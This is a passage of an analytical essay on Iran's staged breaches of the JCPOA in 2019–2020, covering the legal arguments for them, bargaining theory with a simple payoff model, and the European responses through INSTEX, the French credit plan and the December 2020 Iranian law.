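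Other evidence favours the E3. In the passages Zarif quotes, the official statements on the 2018 meetings describe them as reviews of the American withdrawal, held at Iran's request, and do not mention paragraph 36. But when the E3 complained in January 2020, the EU's coordinator, Josep Borrell, named the dispute mechanism in a statement the same day, which The Iran Primer reproduces. On the eve of Iran's first step, Omer Carmi wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Six Potential Nuclear Steps* that Iran might be about to start the 35 days of consultations, which suggests he thought they had not yet begun. Iran probably did enough to raise a dispute, but it let the others treat the meetings as ordinary diplomacy.

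Paragraph 26 gives Iran a simpler argument. The United States had restored the sanctions that the paragraph covers, and Iran did not have to exhaust any procedure first. The E3's statement of January 2020 does not specifically address this argument.

### Russia and China

Russia accepted Iran's case almost entirely. In Iran Watch's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2020), the Russian foreign ministry called the steps retaliatory and even maintained that Iran fully complied with the deal. Polyanskiy (2025), in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, argued for Russia that the steps were lawful under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. China was more cautious. Fu (2025), in *Letter dated 19 August 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China*, excused the steps by writing that American sanctions had forced Iran to reduce its performance, but did not say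 that Iran had a right to take them.

Both diplomats also argued that the E3 had never validly started the procedure, because the Joint Commission had not decided to activate it. Paragraph 36 does not require such a decision. If it did, Iran's 2018 complaint would fail for the same reason, yet Polyanskiy says that Iran had exhausted the procedure. Polyanskiy's stronger point is that paragraph 36 does not specify, for example, how a dispute begins, when the days start to run or which days count. These gaps allowed Iran and the E3 to describe the same meetings very differently.

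### Suspension and countermeasures under general law

Iran might also have relied on general international law. If the JCPOA was a treaty, the rules on breach in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) apply. Under article 60, a party commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. The United States' withdrawal and restoration of sanctions would easily qualify, especially as the ministers had called sanctions relief essential. Article 60 also allows a treaty to be suspended in part, so it does not rule out a staged response.

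Treaty law does restrict whom the response can affect. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits a material breach, the others can suspend or end the treaty for everyone only if they all agree. A party that the breach specially affects can act alone, but, as *International Law Implications of the JCPOA* explains, it can only suspend the treaty, not terminate it. The suspension applies only between that party and the defaulting state, which for Iran was the United States. A wider rule covers treaties, such as disarmament agreements, in which one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. That rule fits poorly here, because the American exit hurt Iran far more than it hurt France or China.

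The other possible justification is the law of countermeasures. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer comply with its obligations. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body that codifies international law, sets out the conditions for countermeasures in its commentary on state responsibility.

The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Iran wrote letters for a year and then set 60-day deadlines, but it addressed these demands to the remaining parties, not to the United States.

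The response must also be proportionate, which the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) define as commensurate with the injury. The United States had abandoned its entire side of the deal. Iran's first two steps took it only slightly over the limits, so they seem well within proportion. The fifth is harder to judge because Iran announced a far broader step than it carried out.

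Countermeasures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Iran's research on advanced centrifuges is the hardest step to defend on this ground. During the drafting, Kamto, a member of the International Law Commission, objected that the words "as far as possible" implicitly allowed irreversible measures. That wording helps Iran a little, but Iran would struggle to show that it needed to choose research. In September 2019 it could have pressured the Europeans in ways that were easier to reverse, for instance by running more of its old IR-1 centrifuges.

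Iran's greatest difficulty is that a state may direct countermeasures only at the wrongdoer. A measure that also breaks an obligation to a third state remains unlawful towards that state. The Commission distinguishes such a breach from side effects. If one state suspends a trade agreement with another, a company that loses business as a result cannot complain. But Iran had promised the E3, as well as Washington, that it would limit enrichment, so it could not exceed the stockpile cap in response to the United States without also breaking its promise to the E3.

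Under general law, Iran needed to show that the E3 were wrongdoers too, and its evidence for this is weaker. The E3 had lifted their sanctions as promised. In paragraph 33 they had also undertaken to agree with Iran on steps to ensure its access to trade, finance and energy, and in July 2018 they promised practical solutions. They delivered very little of this, but they had promised only to look for a way around American sanctions and had not guaranteed that they would find one. Polyanskiy cites a clearer European departure, the decision in October 2023 not to lift a further set of sanctions, but that came more than four years after Iran's first step and so cannot justify that step.

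The Commission allows states to replace its rules with special ones, and paragraph 36 suits Iran much better than general law does. It lets a complaining party stop performing its commitments under the deal, even if this also affects parties that were not at fault. But Iran had to follow the procedure to use that remedy, so its case still depends on whether the letter of 10 May 2018 started that procedure.

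### If the deal was only a political commitment

Article 60 and the law of countermeasures matter only if the JCPOA was legally binding. Arms Control Law's *Much, Much More on the JCPOA* (2015), published the day after the deal, argues that it was not a treaty, because its drafters described all its commitments as voluntary measures. On that view, Iran needed no legal excuse, because its steps were retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no international obligation, such as ending a voluntary aid programme. By the same reasoning, the American withdrawal did not break a treaty either. Iran's fact sheet, however, describes Iran's own limits as voluntary and the American withdrawal as illegal.

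Polyanskiy and Fu try to resolve this by arguing that the Security Council made the deal binding when it endorsed it in Resolution 2231. The resolution's wording gives them limited support, because the Council "decides" on ending or restoring sanctions but only "urges" full implementation of the deal. If they are right, Iran's nuclear limits also became binding, and Iran would need paragraphs 26 and 36 even more to justify its steps.

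Snapback did not depend on the answer. Under the Council's binding decision, the 30 days would begin when a participant notified the Council of significant non-performance. Iran could therefore break a purely political promise and still face binding UN sanctions. The E3 told the United Nations (2025) that they had completed that procedure on 28 September 2025.

### How the legal claim helped the tactic

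Iran could benefit from the legal argument without winning it. The deal's text allowed for a participant that had stopped performing only some of its commitments, so Iran could claim a recognised position between compliance and exit. After the fourth step, Crisis Group quoted a senior Iranian diplomat as saying that Iran was still in compliance and was only exercising its rights under paragraph 36. Some outside observers had found the early version of this claim persuasive, including Esfandiary, who wrote in May 2019 that the first measures fell in a grey area and did not put Iran in breach. The claim also gave Russia and China a reason to oppose sending the matter to the Security Council.

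The E3 rejected Iran's claim that it was acting under the deal, but did not treat the steps as withdrawal. After Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow, the E3 and the EU called this inconsistent with the deal and urged Iran to reverse it (German Federal Foreign Office, *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers*, 2019). Their reasons for not treating the steps as withdrawal were probably more practical than legal. In May 2019 the French defence minister, Florence Parly, said that nothing would be worse than Iran leaving the agreement, according to the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper. Because Iran insisted that it was acting under the deal, the E3 could respond under the deal too, which made it easier for them to try to keep Iran in it.

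The argument also constrained Iran. To present each step as a remedy, Iran had to keep offering to resume full performance, and it could not easily have used the same argument to defend a secret plant. By relying on paragraph 36, Iran also accepted the authority of the procedure that the E3 could use to restore UN sanctions.

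## How a partial breach puts pressure on the other parties

Iran's legal claim gave the other parties a reason not to treat its steps as withdrawal, but no reason to offer Iran anything in return for stopping. During Iran's year of full compliance, many in Tehran had come to see the Europeans as free-riders. In *60 days to save the JCPOA*, a May 2019 analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations, an Iranian official explains that sticking to the deal did not change American or European calculations. To change them, Iran had to make the Europeans worse off, but not so much that they would give up on the deal.

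### Threats that make someone act

The economist Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting something, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone do something. A party that deters can prepare and wait, but one that compels usually has to start doing something unpleasant and continue until the other side acts, because starting is often the only way to show that it is serious. Iran's steps were an attempt at compellence, because it wanted the Europeans to restore its oil and banking trade.

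Schelling derives several requirements from this. The party applying the pressure must be able to bear it until it works. It must set a deadline that gives the others enough time to comply, but not so much that they can put off complying. It must also be able to stop or reverse the pressure, or the others gain nothing by giving way. Surplus enriched uranium suits these requirements well, because Iran could add to it steadily and get rid of it later. A nuclear test would have been much more frightening, but Iran could not have reversed it.

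Small steps also exploit the vagueness of other people's commitments. Schelling illustrates these "salami tactics" with a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and no single movement seems worth a quarrel. Most commitments have a threshold below which nobody enforces them, and nobody knows exactly where it is. The JCPOA's threshold was "significant non-performance", which each complaining party judged for itself. ECFR thought Iran's first step was unlikely to reach that threshold, but warned that later steps might cross European red lines.

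Iran wanted the other parties to react to its breaches, which is why it announced each one. A party using salami tactics wants the ground it gains by each small trespass and does best if nobody reacts, so it often pretends that a trespass was accidental. For Iran, a step small enough for the Europeans to ignore was safe but useless as leverage. A party that breaches an agreement to win concessions therefore has to go further than one that merely hopes to get away with it, and it runs a greater risk of going too far.

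That risk creates pressure because a collapse would hurt both sides. Schelling imagines a driver blocked by another car. Driving at it at full speed might force it to move or cause a crash. The driver can instead slowly nudge its fender, breaking a few lights, and still back off if the other car stays put. Iran's steps resembled the nudge. They also left it to the Europeans to decide whether to end the deal. Brewer and Tabatabai thought that if the deal had to collapse, Iran preferred to make the Europeans end it, because Iran would have lost the diplomatic high ground by leaving.

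### Bargaining within an agreement

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers another way to understand why Iran stayed. Dissatisfied members of an organisation can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice), and their complaints carry more weight when they could credibly leave. Hirschman treats a boycott as a mixture of the two, because boycotters stop buying but promise to return if the seller changes its ways. Graduated noncompliance is a kind of partial boycott. Each step makes exit more believable, while the offer to return gives the other parties a reason to listen. On this view, small visible steps should work best when the other parties value the member's participation and think it could manage outside.

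The political scientist Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, studies what happens when states must agree on terms and then enforce them. His argument also covers renegotiation, where one party threatens to stop cooperating unless the terms of an existing deal change. His main example is a state, usually the United States, that threatens a trade war to gain better access to foreign markets.

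In Fearon's model of enforcement, a state gains from breaking an agreement only until the others notice and respond. Suppose it receives $a$ a year while it cheats unnoticed and $z$ while both sides cooperate, and loses $k$ a year once cooperation has ended for good. If it discounts the future at a rate $d$ and the others take a time $\Delta$ to respond, it will keep the agreement when

$$d\Delta \le \ln\frac{a+k}{a-z}.$$

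This condition is easier to meet when the delay is shorter. Iran told inspectors what it was doing, so it gained almost nothing from surprise. Its steps therefore look much more like Fearon's bargaining than like cheating.

Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which both sides suffer without an agreement until one of them accepts the other's terms. Take the total yearly benefit of cooperation as 1, and let $g$ be the difference between a state's better and worse deal. If the two states lose $k_1$ and $k_2$ a year by not cooperating, and neither gives way at once, the expected wait is

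$$\frac{g}{d\,(1+k_1+k_2-g)}.$$

In one of his examples, where $g$ is 1, both costs are 5 and the discount rate is 10 per cent, the average wait is a year. Halving the discount rate doubles the wait. States that care more about the future find an agreement easier to enforce, but they also have more to gain from holding out for better terms.

This implies that a staged breach leads to a long standoff more often than a quick concession, especially when the agreement is meant to last many years. It also implies that a party shows little resolve by taking a step from which it loses little. When neither side knows how much the other is suffering, the one that loses least holds out longest, and its willingness to keep accepting losses reveals its strength. Iran lost little by its first step. It gave better evidence of resolve by continuing after the Europeans had begun to threaten a response.

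Two of Fearon's assumptions fit Iran's case poorly. First, he assumes that any observed violation of an agreement in force ends cooperation permanently, though he chose this rule for convenience and his results do not depend on it. Under this rule, a tiny breach would end cooperation just as a total one would, so a party would break an agreement in stages only if it expected the others to respond in proportion. Second, he allows only two possible deals. Real negotiators can compromise, which may shorten the standoff, though Fearon notes that long delays are still possible when each side is unsure what the other would accept.

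### How much nuclear capability is useful

Countries bargained with their nuclear programmes long before 2019. *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) cites a 1975 American intelligence assessment that several allies had used the possibility of building a bomb to win concessions from Washington. Japan, for example, had linked its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then controlled.

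Volpe argues that as a state using its nuclear program as leverage moves closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more believable, but its promise to stop in return for concessions becomes less so. The best position, which he calls a "Goldilocks zone", comes when the state first becomes able to produce the material for a weapon. A state without that ability is easy to stop. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a doctoral dissertation, gives the example of South Korea in the 1970s, which had only contracts for French equipment. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and Seoul cancelled its order for a plant to extract plutonium.

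Beyond the Goldilocks zone, additional capability brings diminishing returns. The state must give up more to make its promise convincing, and a mature programme is harder to redirect. Volpe contrasts 1994, when North Korea's moderate threat and adequate promise produced a deal, with 2007, when it was much less willing to disable its weapons programme.

Iran had been enriching uranium since 2006, so by 2019 it was well past the point that Volpe considers best. His theory predicts that each further step would add little to Iran's leverage while making its promise to return harder to believe. But Volpe also lists limits on breakout capacity and confidence-building measures among the ways to make such a promise credible, and the JCPOA already provided both. By keeping the inspectors and most of the limits in place, Iran lost less of that assurance than it would have by leaving.

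### A simple model

None of these writers proposes the following model, which is only an illustration of how their ideas fit together. Suppose the other parties value the intact agreement at $V$ and its collapse at $W$. A breach has a size $x$, from 0 for full compliance to 1 for abandoning every limit, and costs them $Lx$. The concession that the breaching party wants would cost them $C$. If they make it, the breaching party reverses its steps, except for a share $r$ of the damage that it cannot undo. The others can then choose between:

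- tolerating the breach, which leaves them with $V - Lx$;
- conceding, which leaves them with $V - C - rLx$;
- ending the agreement, which leaves them with $W$.

Conceding is better than tolerating when the damage they would get rid of is worth more than the price, so that $L(1-r)x > C$. The breach must therefore be larger than

$$x = \frac{C}{L(1-r)}.$$

Ending the agreement is better than tolerating the breach when $V - Lx < W$, which happens once the breach is larger than

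$$x = \frac{V-W}{L}.$$

This is the breaking point. A step can work if it is large enough to be worth buying off but does not reach the breaking point. Such a step exists only if

$$C < (1-r)(V-W).$$

So the others' loss from the concession must be smaller than their loss from collapse minus the damage that the breaching party cannot undo. This condition does not depend on $L$, which affects how large a step has to be but not whether any step can work.

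The table shows what each choice is worth to the other parties when $V$ is 10, $W$ is 4, $L$ is 12 and $C$ is 3. Two more columns cover a breach that is only half reversible and a concession that lowers their payoff by 7.

| Size of breach | Tolerate | Concede (C = 3, r = 0) | Concede (C = 3, r = 0.5) | Concede (C = 7, r = 0) | End the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.8 | 7 | 6.4 | 3 | 4 |
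| 0.25 | 7.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 5.2 | 7 | 4.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 7 | 4.0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 2.8 | 7 | 3.4 | 3 | 4 |

If the breach is fully reversible, the useful range runs from 0.25 to 0.5. Below 0.25, the others would rather tolerate the breach than make the concession. If half of the damage is permanent, the range disappears, because the others won't concede until the breach reaches 0.5, and by then they are ready to end the agreement. If the others would lose 7 by conceding, no useful range exists, because they would lose only 6 if the agreement collapsed.

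The upper limit of 0.5 needs a further assumption. At 0.6, tolerating the breach is worse for the other parties than collapse, but conceding to a fully reversible breach is still worth 7 to them, compared with 4 for ending the agreement. They would concede if they trusted the offer to return to compliance. The limit holds if the agreement ends automatically at the breaking point, or if the other parties have stopped believing the offer. The JCPOA had no automatic trigger, since a participant had to choose to start snapback, so the limit there depended on whether the other parties still believed Iran's offer.

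If the other parties give up 3 and end the agreement when the breaching party does not return to compliance, they are left with 1. If they think the chance of a genuine return is $q$, giving up 3 is worth $7q + (1-q)$ to them, which is more than 4 only if $q$ is above one half. A party that goes past the breaking point can therefore still succeed, but only if the others think it more likely than not to keep its word.

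### Why take several steps

The breaching party could go straight to a breach of 0.3 and wait if it knew all these numbers. It does not know them, so small steps help it find the useful range. If a quarter of the damage is permanent, for instance, that range runs from 0.33 to 0.5. Steps of 0.3 would miss it by going from 0.3 to 0.6, while steps of 0.15 would reach 0.45 on the third step.

A party that breaches in steps can also threaten the next step, and this matters most when the damage is hard to undo. In the case where half the damage is permanent, suppose the breach stands at 0.2 and the breaching party warns that it will soon go to 0.4. If the others concede at once, they recover 1.2 from the existing breach and avoid the full loss of 2.4 from the next step. The total of 3.6 is more than the 3 they give up by conceding, so they should concede. If they wait until the step is complete,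 conceding recovers only 2.4, and they should refuse.

An irreversible step is more useful as a warning than once it has been taken, provided that the other parties believe the warning. Iran's centrifuge research of September 2019 was irreversible because its engineers would keep what they learned whatever the Europeans did next. Iran used a threat well when it gave 60 days' notice before raising its enrichment level. It gave no serious warning about Fordow, so the Europeans had nothing definite to prevent, although most of that step could still be undone.

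### What a concession costs

Giving way can mean more than giving up money or trade, because it can look like rewarding a violation. Perkovich (2016), in *Looking Back*, a study of the negotiations that led to the JCPOA, distinguishes two ways of seeing a nuclear dispute. People who see it as a disagreement about what is fair find compromise between equals natural, while people who see it as a matter of enforcing rules expect the authorities to compel a violator and object to rewarding one. The major powers had mostly seen the dispute with Iran as a matter of enforcing rules, but Perkovich argues that they had to bargain once they were unwilling to fight a war to enforce compliance. Iran's claim that its steps were a legal remedy could make a concession easier to justify, because the Europeans could then present it as settling a dispute.

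Publicity could make it even harder for the other parties to comply. Schelling points out that giving in to compellence is conspicuous. A state that stays where it is can say that it never meant to move, but a state that suddenly does what someone demanded has plainly given way. ECFR records that in May 2019 the Europeans formally rejected "any ultimatums" while promising to keep working on a trade channel that Iran wanted. Iran had to make its steps public to put pressure on them, but a public deadline made it more embarrassing for them to comply. Schelling suggests that vague or private demands can be easier to meet for this reason.

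A party may also demand something that the other side has no power to give. The American bombing of North Vietnam was meant to weaken the insurgents in the South, but Schelling suspects that even the North Vietnamese government did not know how much control it had over them. In the model, a concession that is out of reach is infinitely hard to make, so no breach of any size can obtain it. ECFR warned in May 2019 that Iran needed more realistic expectations of what Europe could do despite American sanctions. It proposed smaller measures, such as letting Iran bring home its own money from European banks. A smaller demand is more likely to be within the others' power, but may not be worth much to the party that makes it.

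### Several parties, accidents and retaliation

The model treats the other parties as one actor with a known breaking point. In practice they may differ, and under the JCPOA any one of them could start the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Suppose most of them value collapse at 4 but one values it at 7. That party's breaking point is 0.25, which is also where a concession starts to be worthwhile for the rest. If that party can end the agreement alone, no useful range is left. The breaching party therefore has to base its decisions on the party quickest to give up on the agreement, even if another would make the concession.

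Uncertainty can also help the breaching party. In the basic model, a breach of 0.15 is too small to win a concession, because tolerating it leaves the other parties with 8.2. But suppose the breach also creates a one-in-three chance that the agreement collapses by accident or miscalculation. Tolerating it is then worth only 6.8 to them, less than the 7 they would get from a concession that removes the risk. The drawback of using shared risk as pressure is that the breaching party faces the same one-in-three chance of losing the agreement.

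Miscalculation was a realistic danger in 2019. According to ECFR, most Europeans had expected Iran to keep complying until the 2020 American election because they saw no other rational course for it. They had paid too little attention to Iran's domestic politics and the economic pressure it faced.

The others may also retaliate by withholding part of what they owe. France said in May 2019 that it would consider sanctions if Iran violated the deal. If retaliation recovers a third of the damage, $L$ falls from 12 to 8, and the useful range for a fully reversible breach rises to between 0.375 and 0.75. The breaching party must then take larger steps to have the same effect, and the retaliation hurts it too. The dispute becomes Fearon's war of attrition, where the outcome depends on who can bear the losses longer.

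### Whether the pressure will stop

A threat works only if giving way ends it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, describes an assurance dilemma in which the steps a party takes to make its threats more credible and severe tend to make its promise to stop less believable. It explains that a target may expect to suffer whatever it does, since the threatening party may have other demands, may not control its allies or its own hard-liners, or may ask for more because the target's concessions reveal something it did not know.

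South Africa's leaders refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because they thought sanctions over apartheid would continue anyway. When Japan offered concessions in 1941 in response to the American oil embargo, President Roosevelt set further conditions, and Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end. The same work attributes Iran's acceptance of the JCPOA partly to better assurance. The Obama administration had separated its nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy, and legislation had limited Congress's oversight of sanctions relief.

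These cases mostly involve strong states threatening weaker ones. In 2019 Iran was the weaker party, but the Europeans had a similar reason for doubt. In the model, if the others expect a full return only with probability $q$ and would otherwise have to live with the breach, the condition becomes

$$C < q(1-r)(V-W).$$

Doubt about the breaching party's word thus has the same effect as damage that it cannot undo. If the breach is fully reversible and the price is 3, $q$ must be above one half. If a quarter of the damage is permanent, $q$ must be above two-thirds. Volpe's later book, *Leveraging Latency*, gives this trade-off between threat and assurance as the main reason why more power often makes compellence less likely to succeed. If each step increases $x$ but lowers $q$, a breaching party can weaken its position by pressing harder.

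Iran's demand stayed nearly constant, and inspectors could confirm a return to the limits, which should have reassured the Europeans. But Brewer and Tabatabai describe a parallel campaign against oil tankers and oil facilities in the region, which they attribute to Iran and see as part of the same effort to impose consequences for American pressure. A European government that met Iran's demand could not be sure that the attacks would end along with the nuclear steps.

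Domestic politics also affected Iran's promise to reverse its steps. Volpe finds that competition between factions in Tehran had undermined Iran's nuclear promises for years. According to Brewer and Tabatabai, the 2019 steps were popular within the Iranian system and boosted Rouhani, which would have made them harder to give up. But Iran's main centres of power had all taken part in the decisions, so an agreement to reverse them might have had broad support. The Europeans also had factions to satisfy. Schelling warns against treating a government as one person, because persuading some of its members may achieve nothing until they gain authority over the rest.

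A threat is most reassuring when it loses its force once the other side complies. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* gives the example of Turkey's threat in 2016 to send Syrian refugees into Europe. The European Union paid to house them in Turkey, which made Turkey less likely to send them on. Diluting surplus uranium would have a somewhat similar effect, since Iran would have to enrich it again, but storing centrifuges would not, because Iran could reinstall them within weeks.

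Iran had a reason to keep the option of resuming its steps. It was asking for oil sales and banking services that the Europeans would have to maintain for years. Schelling notes that when compliance has to continue over time, the party applying the pressure needs a guarantee, a hostage or the ability to start again. Being able to resume its steps would have protected Iran if the Europeans stopped delivering, but it would also have left the Europeans open to another demand.

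## What the steps won and what followed them

Iran wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks, but by January 2020 it could do less of both than when it took its first step. Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Four* (2020) puts Iran's crude exports at about 2.5 million barrels a day in April 2018 and under half a million in December 2019. The United States had started this fall and deepened it shortly before the first step by ending sanctions exemptions for the largest buyers, and Iran's steps did not reverse it. In April 2019 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Iran's economy would shrink by 6 per cent that year, and by October it had raised that figure to 9.5 per cent. In September the United States blacklisted Iran's central bank for a second time, this time under counter-terrorism powers.

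European governments tried to help. They set up a trade channel that completed one sale, and France proposed a large line of credit that Iran never received.

### INSTEX

The E3 announced the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) on 31 January 2019, three months before Iran's first step. Banks feared American penalties, so INSTEX was meant to let European and Iranian companies trade without moving money into or out of Iran. For example, if a German company sells medicine to an Iranian hospital and a French company buys Iranian pistachios, the French buyer pays the German seller and the hospital pays the pistachio grower. INSTEX and a matching Iranian body keep the accounts.

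INSTEX could work only if trade flowed in both directions. Once Europe stopped buying oil, Iran had little else to sell there. Its exports to Europe in the first eight months of 2019 were 94 per cent lower than a year earlier, so INSTEX had few European payments to redirect. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* argues that European governments never worked out how to supply the missing euros. The governments also limited the channel to humanitarian goods, although ECFR notes that Iran had initially expected it to cover oil.

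Iran's first deadline may have hurried the Europeans. They activated INSTEX in late June 2019, around the time of a meeting with Iran in Vienna and days before Iran exceeded its uranium cap. Oweis (2019), in *Iran's attrition strategy pays off in Europe*, took this as a sign that the pressure was working, and the rial gained about 2 per cent on the black market. Abbas Araghchi, then Iran's deputy foreign minister, said the move was not enough, and the first sale through INSTEX took another nine months.

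That sale, completed in March 2020, consisted of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000. At $1.10 to the euro and $58 a barrel, that would buy about 9,500 barrels of oil, which is what Iran exported every five or six minutes in April 2018. In June 2020, the *E3 foreign ministers' statement on the JCPoA*, published by the UK government, still described INSTEX as "fully operational", but INSTEX never completed a second transaction. Its ten shareholder states voted to dissolve it on 9 March 2023.

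Each side blamed the other for INSTEX's failure. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), the E3 accused Iran of blocking every later proposal for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry replied, in the Financial Tribune's *Europe's Lack of Will Behind INSTEX Failure*, that Europe was covering up its dependence on Washington. Bourse & Bazaar, whose author had helped write the first public proposal for such a company, accepts that Iran never fully cooperated but mostly blames Europe. Junior diplomats ran INSTEX at first, and finance ministries and central banks often refused to help them. Iranian obstruction could explain why there was no second sale, but it explains less well the 14 months before the first, when a French official complained to Crisis Group of "too many cooks" as well as problems on Iran's side. Even a well-run INSTEX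 would have sold Iran medicine and food, but Iran was asking for a way to sell oil.

### The French credit line

In August 2019 President Emmanuel Macron made a proposal much closer to what Iran wanted. According to the Arms Control Association's *French Proposal on Hold as Tensions Mount* (2019), Iran would receive a $15 billion line of credit, secured on future oil sales. In exchange, it would return to full compliance and negotiate over regional security and the future of its nuclear programme. The credit was worth about as much as the oil that French, Italian and Spanish refiners bought from Iran in 2017.

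Iran broadly accepted the proposal. Araghchi said in early September that Iran would return to full implementation of the nuclear deal if it received the $15 billion over four months, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Gives Europe Two More Months to Save Nuclear Deal*. A government spokesman said Iran would stick to its commitments if France could get American approval.

France could not get the American waivers its credit plan needed. Without them, French banks that provided the credit would have risked sanctions. On 3 September the French foreign minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, said the whole plan depended on Trump issuing them. The next day Brian Hook, the State Department's coordinator on Iran, ruled out any waivers, and Rouhani announced the third step almost at once.

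Trump seems to have been more open to the idea than his officials. He had shown interest at the G7 summit in Biarritz. The Arms Control Association cites an NBC report that he also raised lifting some sanctions with his national security adviser, John Bolton, who objected and left the job soon afterwards. French diplomats then tried to arrange a meeting between Trump and Rouhani at the United Nations in late September. According to Crisis Group, which interviewed officials from several of the governments involved, the plan failed because Rouhani wanted a clear commitment to lift sanctions before any meeting, while Trump wanted to meet before committing to anything.

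The attack of 14 September on Saudi oil facilities, for which the E3 held Iran responsible, diverted European diplomats from the nuclear deal to calming the region. France tried again in mid-November, proposing a timetable of steps for each side. A few days later, protests over fuel prices spread across Iran. According to Crisis Group, the protests arguably convinced the White House that waiting would work in its favor.

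Macron's plan is the best evidence that the steps had some effect. He was offering to pay Iran to return to compliance, which Iran could not have offered before May 2019 because it was still complying. But he was also offering to pay for calm in the Gulf, where tankers had been under attack since May, so we can't attribute the offer to the nuclear steps alone.

### The European complaint

In November 2019, after Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow, the E3 first said they might use the deal's dispute procedure. On 6 December they told Iran directly that they would have to act unless it changed course. They filed their complaint on 14 January 2020. In their statement, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Europeans Trigger Nuclear Deal Dispute Mechanism* (2020), they said they were not joining the American campaign of "maximum pressure" and wanted to preserve the deal.

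The European governments named Iran's fifth step as the latest reason for their response. In Parliament, the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, quoted Iran's sweeping announcement of the step and said that Iran had left the deal "a shell of an agreement". The step consisted almost entirely of that announcement, yet it drew the strongest European response so far.

American pressure may also have played a part. About a week earlier, the Trump administration had privately threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars unless the three governments started the procedure, according to European officials quoted in Press Herald's *Before EU warned Iran of nuclear deal violations, Trump threatened to impose tariffs* (2020). DW reported that the German defence minister confirmed the threat. Berlin insisted that the threat had no influence on the decision, according to 1848's *Germany confirms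 US car tariff threat over Iran deal*. The E3's warning of 6 December supports Berlin's account, since it came a month before the threat. But the threat and the fifth step came within days of each other, so it is hard to say which settled the timing.

The E3 did not press their complaint. On 24 January the EU's coordinator extended the timetable and reported in the EEAS's *Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants* (2020) that all the participants wanted to keep the deal and agreed they needed more time. In *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action on Iran's nuclear programme*, Erästö calls the complaint largely symbolic, because neither the E3 nor Iran wanted the dispute to reach the Security Council.

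The E3 also opposed Washington when it tried to restore UN sanctions by itself in August 2020. The United States claimed it could still use snapback even though it had left the deal, but thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected the claim. The UN embargo on conventional arms sales to Iran expired on schedule on 18 October. In November 2019 Rouhani had named that expiry as a major benefit of staying in the deal, and Iran obtained it despite having renounced every operational limit.

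### Parliament sets the next steps

Hardliners in Iran had wanted to move faster from the beginning. A senior Iranian official told Crisis Group that hardliners had proposed enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow as the very first step, and had argued for a "big bang" each time since. Rouhani's government announced no sixth step during 2020, although it moved some advanced centrifuges into the main Natanz plant that autumn. In late November, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days parliament, which conservatives and hardliners dominated, passed a law that took much of the choice over further nuclear steps away from the government.

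The text, in NIAC's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, required Iran's atomic energy organisation to start enriching to 20 per cent immediately and to produce at least 120 kg a year at that level. Within three months it had to be running at least 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges and 164 of the newer IR-6s. It also had to plan a new heavy-water reactor and, within five months, open a uranium metal plant. The law contained nearly everything that Iran had held back in 2019, and officials who refused to carry it out faced criminal penalties.

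| | Steps of 2019–2020 | Steps under the December 2020 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The leadership, one at a time | Parliament, all in advance |
| Timing | About every 60 days, by choice | Legal deadlines, from immediately to one year |
| Size | Usually well short of what Iran could do | Minimum amounts, with no maximum |
| Inspectors | Kept their wider access | Would lose it after two months without oil and banking relief |
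| Condition for return | The other parties deliver, above all on oil and banking | They remove all sanctions, including those over human rights and military programmes |

Rouhani opposed the law as harmful to diplomacy, and his spokesman warned that it would make sanctions "permanent" (Iran Times, 2020). The Guardian Council, which vets legislation, extended the deadline for sanctions relief from one month to two. Zarif still promised to implement the law, but said Iran would go no further if the United States and Europe returned to compliance (The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*).

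The law made Iran's threat stronger in one respect, because Rouhani no longer had the authority to cancel the next step and foreign governments had less reason to hope they could talk him out of it. But a fixed threat is useful only if the other side can comply in time. The law set its deadline for Britain, China, France, Germany and Russia, none of which could lift American sanctions. Joe Biden, who wanted to return to the deal, took office on 20 January 2021, about five weeks before inspectors were due to lose their wider access. In 2019 Iran could have answered a promising offer by postponing or shrinking a step, but now its negotiators needed parliament's agreement or a way around the law.

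Iran's path back to compliance also became less clear. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran still described its measures as reversible if the other parties fully removed their sanctions. Under the law, however, the government would first have to report the removal to parliament, whose committees would assess it. The text did not set out what would happen after that.

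### From 20 per cent to war

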